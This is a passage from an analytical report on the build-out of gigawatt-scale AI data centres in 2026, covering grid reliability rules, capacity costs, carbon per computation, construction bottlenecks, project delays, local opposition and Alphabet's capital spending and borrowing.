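The cause is how owners set their protection equipment. A UPS switches to batteries when the voltage leaves a set range, and some units transfer the load to generators after several dips within a minute. These settings protect the servers at one site, but when dozens of neighbouring sites use similar settings, all of the sites react to the same fault. PJM wants data centres to "ride through" short disturbances by staying connected while the voltage or frequency is abnormal. The swings within a training run are a separate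 problem because they occur while a site is working normally.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Texas has gone furthest in setting ride-through rules. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes ERCOT's requirements and the detailed computer models it uses to check compliance. Cooper's *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026) reports that the first sites built to the standard are about to open. Cooper argues that firm rules haven't slowed development, though his company, ON.energy, benefits from demand for ride-through equipment.

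National standards are still being developed. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert asking grid companies to take seven "essential actions". According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, these include better models of data centres, tests before they open, and recorders that capture their behaviour during faults. The alert had no direct force over the data centres because NERC's standards don't yet cover them. On 16 July FERC (2026) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year, along with rules for registering data centre owners and operators. NERC submitted a proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). PJM expects ride-through requirements only in a later phase, in 2027, so it filed its own with FERC on 16 November. It also plans to work with existing sites to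 change their settings.

The rules for getting connected are changing separately. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or reform them. The orders cover five subjects:

- faster studies
- protection of other customers from costs
- power plants beside data centres
- new kinds of service for flexible loads
- joint studies of new plants and the loads near them

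FERC suggested defining a "large load" as a new site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* stresses that the orders themselves changed no rules. RMI, an energy research group, points out that the orders also leave out utilities outside the six regions. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

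Five of the operators have submitted reforms (Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Under its plan, PJM would study new plants and new loads together in one year, and would require deposits and proof of readiness earlier to weed out speculative projects. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large customers, objects that a combined queue would slow both kinds of connection (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). In its own estimate, PJM assumes that the earlier deposits will shrink the queue, which nobody can test until the process starts. Other parties had until mid-December to comment, so FERC had not ruled by early December.

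### Who pays for the new capacity

Data centres can raise other customers' bills by pushing up the price of generating capacity or adding the cost of new power lines. They can also lower bills, because a large new customer helps pay for equipment the utility already owns.

PJM runs an annual auction that sets what it pays power plants to be available at peak times. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024 to $333 for the year starting June 2027, the highest that a temporary cap allowed. Covering a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak costs about $2 a month at the old price and $25 at the new one, although other parts of the bill soften or delay the change. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, or 49% of the cost of three auctions, to existing and expected data centres.

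However, a 2025 study of state electricity prices by Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew tended to see smaller price increases between 2019 and 2024, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more units of electricity. Both findings can be true, since growth lowers average prices where there is spare capacity and raises them where supply can't keep up. The laboratory's data end before most of the recent shortage, so the PJM auctions are the better guide to regions where gigawatt sites are now going up.

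Part of the auction's cost also comes from forecasts, which can be wrong. After failing to secure enough supply, PJM planned a special "backstop" purchase of 6,800 megawatts. It delayed the purchase in September 2026 when FERC objected to how the costs would be divided. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts of large loads so much that the purchase might shrink to 630 megawatts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had bought the full amount and the data centres had not arrived, someone would have paid for unneeded plants for years.

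According to the law firm White & Case, FERC wants large customers to sign agreements that guarantee the transmission line owner a minimum payment. This protects households when a developer cancels or uses less power than it reserved. Consumer advocates from five states say the requirement leaves out the cost of upgrades to the wider network (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Loudoun County line supports their point. With its converter stations, it will cost $3.8 billion, or nearly $1.3 million for each megawatt it can deliver, and EUCI reports that customers across PJM will share the cost of the plan that includes it. The line mostly serves data centres, since it is designed to bring 3,000 megawatts to one county of them, though its defenders can argue that a stronger network benefits everyone.

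### Carbon per computation and in total

Google publishes the carbon emissions of its TPUs per operation. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, found that Ironwood causes 3.7 times less carbon per operation than TPU v5p. They measured the power use of Google's whole TPU fleet for a month, multiplied it by the company's average emissions per unit of electricity in 2024, and added emissions from manufacturing, transport and data centre construction. Then they divided the total by the number of operations the chips carried out for actual workloads. The figure includes cooling and host computers but leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

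The headline result uses market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean energy it buys. Location-based accounting ignores those purchases and uses the mix of power on the local grids. Running an Ironwood chip emits 195 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ FLOP by the location-based method, compared with 712 for v5p. Manufacturing and construction make up 8% of Ironwood's location-based total and 23% of its market-based total. Its market-based operating emissions therefore work out to about 57 grams, so Google's purchases lower reported operating emissions by roughly 70%. The ratio between the two chips is nearly the same under both methods, which makes the efficiency gain more certain than the absolute level of emissions.

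Utilisation also matters, because idle chips still draw power. Emissions per operation on the older v5e fell by 43% in 15 months, mainly because Google raised the chips' average utilisation by 72%. Huang and Patterson also credit mixture-of-experts models, but these mostly reduce the number of operations a model needs, which a measure of carbon per operation doesn't capture.

Total emissions can rise even as emissions per operation fall. An Ironwood chip in Google's fleet does five times as much useful work as a v5p, but location-based emissions per operation fell only 3.65-fold, so each Ironwood chip causes about 37% more operating emissions than a v5p. Google is also adding chips. If its computing grew as fast as the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates grow fivefold a year, it would do 25 times as much work after two years. Even with a 3.65-fold drop in emissions per operation,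 its operating emissions would grow almost sevenfold. Google's reported total emissions rose by 11% in 2024, to 11.5 million tonnes, even though clean-energy purchases lowered its data centres' energy emissions by 12%. Much of the increase came from suppliers, including those that make its hardware.

Burning gas on site adds emissions directly. At the fuel use assumed above, running 1.36 gigawatts of Anthropic's generators all year would emit about 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly half of Google's 2024 total. This estimate excludes any methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

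## Building a campus: time, parts, labour and consent

A developer who has secured electricity still needs equipment, workers and a community that will accept the site. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Martucci also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity will come online. Construction hasn't started at many planned sites, so the forecast doesn't mean that 40–50% of the campuses now being built will fail.

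### From bare land to a working cluster

Developers choose a site mainly for its power supply and how soon a customer could use it, according to Goldman Sachs. They also need fibre, usually water, and a lot of land. Epoch AI (2025) expected the largest campuses to reach a fifth the size of Manhattan, or about 12 square kilometres. Most sites need zoning approval, as well as permits for the buildings, the water supply and the exhaust from backup generators.

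| Stage | Main work | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Securing land, requesting power, ordering transformers | Design, permit applications |
| Permits | Zoning, building, air and water approvals | Grid studies, factory work on equipment |
| Earthworks | Clearing, levelling, drains, foundations | Building the substation |
| Shell | Frame, walls and roof | Foundations of the next building |
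| Fit-out | Switchgear, batteries, cables, pipes, pumps | Shell of the next building |
| Plant tests | Trial runs of power and cooling | Delivery of racks |
| Racks | Installing and testing chips and network | Computing in finished halls |

Before the chips arrive, engineers test each hall with load banks, large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. They also flush the cooling pipes and cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. After technicians install the racks, short test jobs reveal which chips and links were faulty on arrival.

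A campus's opening date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, while the average wait for a large transformer in 2025 was 128 weeks, or about 29 months. If a developer ordered the transformer on the day a 15-month construction job began, the finished building would stand idle for 14 months, and faster construction would not bring the opening forward. The opening date therefore usually depends on when full power arrives, so developers order electrical equipment long before they need it.

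Fitting out the building takes a large share of the construction time. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which leaves 7 to 13 months of a typical build for the earthworks and shell.

A campus opens one building at a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 105 megawatts of IT power in September 2025, 211 by the end of that year and 824 by early November 2026. The first buildings could run jobs for more than a year while crews finished the others.

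### Measuring a campus from above

Companies rarely publish the power capacity of their sites, so much of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI explains that it finds campuses through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimates their IT power from the cooling equipment outside the buildings:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant must also remove. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity by counting its fans, measuring their diameter and comparing the unit with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.

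The images show seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. Cooling engineers conventionally count 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so that flow corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

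Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a campus listed at 1,037 megawatts, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Its cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the other estimates it had for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases.

Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

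Permits and company statements help narrow the range. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A known chip count gives a better estimate than cooling equipment, but Epoch AI usually has to infer the chips from what the owner was buying at the time. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of Trillium and Ironwood. Estimates of computing capacity are therefore less certain than estimates of power.

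### The largest sites and how fast they grew

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was second with 946, and Abilene was third with 824. Epoch AI moved Colossus 2 into first place in an update later that month.

| Campus | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
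|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which do less work per watt in these estimates.

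Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates suggest that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rose by about 40% a year and that the rest of the growth came from more power.

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished sites. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI also expected five campuses to pass a gigawatt by July 2026. Those dates can be checked against its later data, using its default PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

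- **New Carlisle**, due in January, passed a gigawatt by late March.
- **Colossus 2**, due in February, passed it by mid-June, about 16 months after work began instead of 12.
- **Abilene**, due in July, had passed it by early November.
- **Prometheus**, due in May, was probably still below it at the end of November.
- **Fairwater Atlanta**, a borderline case due in March, was probably below it too.

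Even at a PUE of 1.4, the last two would have had only about 950 and 890 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates of some sites, so not all of these gaps are construction delays. Building a gigawatt in sixteen months is still very fast, and a delay of a few months is short compared with the years many developers wait for a grid connection.

These build times come from projects that had already overcome the hardest obstacles. Epoch AI adds a planned campus only after construction has begun and if the project has a significant chance of completion. It counts build time from when crews visibly clear the land. A developer starting today without land, permits or power should expect a longer wait.

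### Why Google's TPUs are spread over many campuses

No Google campus is among the five largest, although Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 megawatts. Google has many medium-sized campuses instead. The table gives Epoch AI's August and September 2026 estimates for four of them, from its pages *Google New Albany*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Lincoln*.

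| Campus | IT power | H100 equivalents | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany, Ohio | 333 MW | 324,000 | none listed |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 395 MW and 904,000 by late 2028 |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 MW | 339,000 | none listed |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | 141 MW | 198,000 | 283 MW and 672,000 by late 2027 |

Together, these four have 948 megawatts, about as much as Colossus 2 had at the start of November. The ranking also understates Google's position because Epoch AI generally treats buildings more than about 10 kilometres apart as separate data centres. Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are in one urban area, and Lincoln is about 80 kilometres away. Google's four sites there have about 850 megawatts in total, slightly more than Abilene.

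Google's growth at existing campuses helps explain the pattern. Epoch AI's figures for Omaha rise from 79 megawatts to 158 and then 237, and Council Bluffs grew in the same steps. That suggests a standard building of about 79 megawatts, enough to power nearly eight Ironwood pods. A utility can probably supply power to another building of this size much sooner than to a new gigawatt site, and Google already has land, staff and fibre at its existing campuses. Google has also trained single models across several data centres, so it has less need than its competitors to concentrate its computing at one site.

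New chips also let Google add computing capacity at old campuses without a matching increase in power. Epoch AI projects that Omaha's power will grow by a factor of 1.7 by late 2028 and its computing capacity by a factor of 4.5. Google can achieve part of the increase in capacity by installing newer TPUs in new buildings and part by replacing old TPUs.

Google is now building on a larger scale in Texas. AI Magazine's *Inside Google’s US$40bn Texas Data Centres Powering US AI* describes new campuses in Armstrong and Haskell counties and the expansion of existing ones in Ellis County. The Armstrong County campus, called Goodnight, is a joint project with the developer Crusoe. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that Crusoe had applied for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant there. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Goodnight would reach 2 million H100 equivalents by October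 2027, more than any site has today.

Google has also started building a data centre in Gray and Roberts counties alongside more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and battery capacity. Google and its partner Intersect intend to open the data centre and its power supply at the same time, according to *Gigawatt Scale Data Center and Energy Project Kicks Off in Texas* (Oladimeji, 2026). Neither would then stand idle waiting for the other, but a delay to one would also delay the other.

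### Chips and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the TPUs, also makes Nvidia's GPUs, so Google and Nvidia compete for space in the same factories. TSMC first prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Then, in a step called advanced packaging, it mounts the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, because ordinary circuit boards can't carry so many connections in such a small space. Packaging needs its own factories and machines, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay chips whose silicon is already finished.

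Packaging also puts expensive parts at risk, because one bad connection can ruin a whole chip. Ironwood has two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) and eight memory stacks. If TSMC could attach each of these ten parts successfully 99% of the time, only about 90% of the finished packages would work:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only companies that make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes. Each gigabyte takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A gigawatt of Ironwood, or 921,600 chips, needs 7.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory holding 177 petabytes. New memory factories take years to build, so the manufacturers can't respond quickly when several AI companies raise their orders at once.

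Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, but it has long relied on Broadcom, an American chip company, to turn the design into a layout that TSMC can manufacture. Broadcom also supplies the circuits for high-speed data transfer between chips and manages production. For the eighth generation, press reports name Broadcom as Google's partner on the 8t and MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, as its partner on the 8i. A second partner gives Google more engineers and a better position to negotiate prices, but it does little to ease the shortage of manufacturing capacity because both companies depend on TSMC.

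Published accounts differ on whether TSMC makes the eighth-generation TPUs with its 3-nanometre process or its newer 2-nanometre one. Judging by timing alone, the 3-nanometre process seems more likely, because the chips were announced in early 2026 and TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres only in late 2025.

Forecasts of TPU output differ far more. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2027 from about 3 million chips to 5 million, and its forecast for 2028 from 3.2 million to 7 million. At Ironwood's 1.085 kilowatts per chip, the extra 2 million chips in 2027 would need 2.2 gigawatts, almost as much as Microsoft plans for its Wisconsin campus.

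Analysts have to estimate TPU production from indirect evidence, such as suppliers' revenue and the packaging capacity that Google has reserved. They can also disagree on what to count, since an Ironwood chip contains two processor dies. Their estimates can be checked against data centre capacity. Five million Ironwood chips would need 5.4 gigawatts of IT power, about a third of what all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had at the end of November 2026. Even if TSMC delivered that many chips in a year, Google and its customers might not have enough powered halls to install them in.

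### Transformers, switchgear and electricians

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, with special steel and a lot of copper, and few factories can make the biggest ones. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that connect circuits and isolate faults, is also scarce. Particle.news' *AI Data Center Buildout Hits Grid Bottlenecks, Forcing Delays and Off-Grid Plans* cites a Bloomberg report that waits for such equipment can reach five years. The average wait for large transformers is about half that.

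On-site power plants face delays too. A large plant needs step-up transformers to raise the voltage from its generators, and Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* puts the average wait for them at more than three years. Buying turbines early therefore helps only if the developer also orders the transformers early.

Data centres need unusually many electricians because so much of the building consists of power equipment. US electrical apprenticeships usually last four or five years, longer than it takes to build most campuses, so contractors can't train new electricians in time to fix a shortage during a project. They can hire workers from other kinds of construction. Juriga and Ray (2026) report in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* that US spending on data centre construction grew by more than 32% in 2025, while construction spending overall fell by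 more than 1%. But an electrician who wires houses needs further training to work on medium-voltage switchgear, and many of the new sites are far from large cities.

Contractors also move work into factories, where crews assemble complete electrical rooms or pumping units and ship them to the site. Factory crews can work in any weather while site crews pour the foundations. This shortens fit-out but requires the owner to settle the design earlier, which conflicts with Google's aim of choosing equipment as late as possible.

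Companies see different obstacles depending on their part in the project. In Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), 53% of developers named permits as an obstacle, 65% of providers named supply chains, and 50% of operators named construction costs.

### How many projects are late

Headlines in 2026 claimed that around half of all planned data centres were delayed or cancelled. Most of these claims seem to come from a forecast published in February by Sightline Climate, a research company. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline found 140 projects worldwide, totalling 16 gigawatts, that were due to open that year. Sightline expected 30–50% of them to be late.

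Sightline had reason to be pessimistic, since 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late, according to Latitude Media. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang said developers had planned those projects before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with Sightline's own data. Only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction in February, and the other 11 showed no sign of work. If building takes at least 12 months, those 11 gigawatts, or 69% of the total, would not be finished by the end of the year. Either some sites had made progress that Sightline couldn't see, or more than 50% of the capacity will be late.

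In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported an estimate from Currence, an energy research company, with the same 16, 5 and 11 gigawatts and the same range of 30–50%. Those numbers should have changed in five months as developers broke ground, so this was probably the February count repeated, not independent confirmation.

As others repeated the estimate, a forecast that some capacity would open late became a claim that half of all projects were already in trouble. KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), an article on a local television station's website, has a headline about why nearly half of all planned projects "are" delayed or cancelled. The article came from ProLift, which moves heavy equipment and has an interest in showing how hard data centres are to build.

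Counts of projects that opponents have stopped measure something else.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | December 2025 and January 2026 | 26 projects cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects worth $130 billion blocked or delayed |
| Goldman Sachs | January to October 2026 | 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed, 76 of them linked to opposition |

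Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites the Guardian's count, Fortune (2026) describes Data Center Watch's, and Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, gives Goldman Sachs's figures. Goldman Sachs probably used a stricter definition of delay than Data Center Watch, because if both had counted the same things, their figures would mean that opponents stopped almost no projects between April and October. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a company that sells security and risk research, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

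None of the three counts measures how much computing capacity the industry lost, since some of the cancelled projects were probably speculative. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new electricity tariffs and other measures meant to weed out such projects. If they work, cancellations will rise without any fall in construction. Business Report notes that about 600 gigawatts of proposed US projects still need a power supply, while 183 have signed agreements with utilities. It adds that projects are usually finished once construction starts, because by then the developer has secured workers, equipment and money.

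Delays at individual campuses are better evidence than national percentages. The delay of at least six months at Fairwater Wisconsin matters more to a company planning a training run than the loss of many sites that never had a power contract.

### Local opposition and moratoria

A Gallup poll cited by Business Report found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. S&P Global reports opposition in all the leading US data centre markets. An Invera Energy analysis, described in Power Magazine, compared responses to data centres with responses to wind and solar projects in the same regions. People judged wind and solar projects mainly by land use and appearance, and data centres by their effect on electricity, water and local infrastructure.

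The PJM capacity auctions and Google's share of the water in The Dalles give these concerns some basis. Residents also worry about noise and exhaust from generators, and a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, also cites fear of AI's effect on jobs, which no change to a building's design can address.

Opponents have the most influence before construction, when a project still needs a zoning vote. Fortune reports that the developer of a 250-megawatt facility withdrew after the zoning rules changed. Residents had organised petitions and protests over water, air quality and costs, and one asked who would pay for improvements to the utility's network. Latitude Media reports that Google withdrew a proposed data centre in Indiana in 2025 after residents raised concerns about water, utility bills and the rural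 landscape.

Some local governments have adopted moratoria, which suspend new approvals while officials write rules for data centres. Even a year's pause can end a project, because lenders may withdraw, or the developer may lose its place in a power queue or move to another county. But officials often have no rules on noise, water or generators that suit a site of this size, and an approval is hard to reverse once the building is up.

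The analytics company Orennia estimates that the November 2026 midterm elections created new risk for 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is more than 150 times the IT power of the largest campus, so much of it was probably never going to be built. But Google has some of its largest projects in Texas and Ohio.

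Developers respond partly by changing how they choose sites. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm that advises them, writes that local politics and regulation now matter alongside access to power. Mills reports that technology companies are also considering whether to fund power plants and transmission lines directly, which would address the complaint that households pay for them.

Many of the largest planned projects would generate their own power. Currence found that projects that would generate some or all of their power on site make up fewer than 10% of those announced but nearly half of the capacity. On-site generation eases pressure on the local grid, but a gas plant also brings exhaust and noise closer to neighbours.

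Denning suggests much smaller data centres in people's backyards. These could serve users, but the links between homes are far too slow for chips that have to exchange gradients at every training step. For large training runs, developers still need a few communities willing to host a very large campus.

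## What a gigawatt costs and who pays

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an AI data centre typically costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounted for $30 billion of the estimate, and land, construction, power equipment and cooling for the other $14 billion. The chips and servers wear out or become obsolete long before the building does.

Epoch AI also gave a lower figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which supports fewer servers than a gigawatt of server power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.3, Epoch AI's typical ratio of facility power to server power, gives $34 billion. A less efficient site with a ratio of 1.4 would come to $31 billion. The largest campuses cost far more in total, and Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to cost more than $100 billion by completion.

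Other estimates range more widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein's figure equals about 5,900 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system at $5.9 million each, or 169 kilowatts per rack. Each rack draws only around 130 kilowatts, so Bernstein was probably counting facility power, and on that basis its estimate nearly matches Epoch AI's. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia had later, more expensive GPUs in mind.

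### The cost of a year

Chips and buildings last for different lengths of time, so a yearly cost is more useful than a purchase price. The owner has to recover the price of the equipment over its life and also earn a return on the money tied up in it. A standard formula combines the two:

yearly charge = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the annual return investors require and n is the life of the equipment in years. In a later cost model, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and network equipment by 0.24 and the price of buildings by 0.13. These factors correspond to a required return of 11.5% a year, with hardware that lasts six years and buildings that last twenty.

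Epoch AI assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and equipment that draws 71% of its rated power on average. A data centre with a gigawatt of IT capacity would therefore use 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table applies these assumptions to the 2025 construction costs.

| Item | Price per gigawatt of IT power | Yearly factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
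| Servers and network | $30 billion | 0.24 | $7.2 billion |
| Land, building, power and cooling | $14 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $44 billion | | $9.6 billion |

Hardware makes up three quarters of the yearly cost and electricity only 6%. By this estimate, a 100-day training run using a gigawatt costs about $2.6 billion, and each percentage point of goodput is worth $26 million.

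Epoch AI's own model gives a lower total of $8.5 billion a year, even though it also includes maintenance, staff, taxes and water, so its construction costs must be lower than the 2025 estimate. If hardware and buildings fell in price by the same proportion, they now cost at most $39 billion per gigawatt. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with older servers, gave the equivalent of $10.8 billion.

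The most important assumption is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. No plausible change in electricity prices would matter as much.

### Why idle chips cost more than their power

At $7.2 billion a year, a gigawatt of hardware costs 82 cents for every kilowatt-hour it could use. The electricity, including cooling, costs 9.5 cents. Once a company has the chips, leaving them idle costs about $600 million a month, nearly nine times as much as the power to run them.

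Developers accept expensive electricity if it arrives early because doubling the price of power for a year would cost as much as leaving the chips idle for one month. Anthropic's $3.4 billion of gas generators could power about 1.25 gigawatts of computing, and at these prices that much hardware costs $9 billion a year. The generators would pay for themselves if they let the chips start four and a half months sooner.

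The comparison holds only for chips that have already arrived, because a company that knows its power will be late can try to postpone delivery. But developers reserve chips and memory years ahead, and a company that postpones an order may lose its place in the queue.

### What TPUs change

Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips. It doesn't publish what a TPU costs to make, but forecasts of its sales to other companies give a rough idea. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, who expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. Nowak assumes a gross margin of 30%, so the systems would cost Google about $18 billion per gigawatt to make, compared with the $30 billion in Epoch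 AI's estimate.

| Hardware | Price per gigawatt | Total yearly cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-based, 2025 estimate | $30 billion | $9.6 billion |
| TPUs at Nowak's sale price | $26 billion | $8.7 billion |
| TPUs at Google's implied cost | $18 billion | $6.8 billion |

On these numbers, Google's own computing costs 29% less per gigawatt than Nvidia's, while a customer who buys TPUs saves only 9%. Google keeps about two thirds of the cost advantage as profit. Idle TPUs also cost less than idle GPUs, but they cost Google about five times as much as their electricity.

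The real advantage may be smaller, because these figures leave out what Google spends on designing the chips and their software. If Nowak's gigawatts refer to facility power, the hardware for a gigawatt of IT power would cost up to 30% more. Some chips may also do more computing per gigawatt than others. TPUs seem competitive on this measure, since Epoch AI's estimates work out to about 1,400 H100 equivalents per megawatt for Google's Lincoln and Council Bluffs campuses, against 1,240 for OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

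Amazon reports a similar benefit from its own chips. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, the company says Trainium2 offers about 30% better price performance than comparable GPUs, and Trainium3 improves on Trainium2 by another 30–40%. Amazon sells access to both chips, so these figures are partly advertising.

### Alphabet's spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Most of the money went into data centres, servers and chips. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to the end of June. Free cash flow is the cash the business brings in minus what it spends on long-lived assets.

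| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0 billion | $48.4 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9 billion | $52.4 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7 billion | $45.8 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9 billion | $39.1 billion | −$5.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | $42.3 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, up from $91 billion in 2025. To reach that, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year. If operations bring in $42 billion again, the shortfall for the quarter will be $21–31 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would pay for about 4.5 gigawatts, or 6 with TPUs at Google's implied cost. But some of that money goes into ordinary servers, offices and new chips for existing buildings.

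Free cash flow turned negative partly because capital expenditure rose, but cash from operations also fell. It was 13% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, although operating profit was 30% higher. Rijo attributes this mainly to money tied up in unpaid bills, taxes and inventory. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, probably because it was building TPU systems for sale.

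### Borrowing and selling shares

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet issued about $80 billion of long-term notes and raised $62 billion by selling shares. It bought back no shares in that period, whereas it had spent $28 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

Alphabet borrowed in six currencies in the first half of the year. Some of the sterling notes, which may have helped to pay for Google's chips, run for a century and fall due in 2126. The dollar notes carry an average interest rate of 4.8%, well below the 11.5% return in the example above. In June the company also raised $49.6 billion by selling shares, including a $10 billion private sale to Berkshire Hathaway and $19 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into ordinary shares.

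This is much more than the data centres have needed so far. Over the nine months, capital expenditure exceeded cash from operations by only $4.8 billion. Alphabet also spent about $35 billion to buy the security firm Wiz and the energy developer Intersect, and $22 billion on stakes in private companies in the first half of the year. Much of the rest is reserved for future spending.

Alphabet has already committed to a large part of that future spending. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that the company had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, up from $811 billion three months earlier. Signed leases that haven't started add $130.5 billion, bringing the total above $1 trillion. The purchase commitments alone equal nearly two years of Alphabet's revenue at its current rate.

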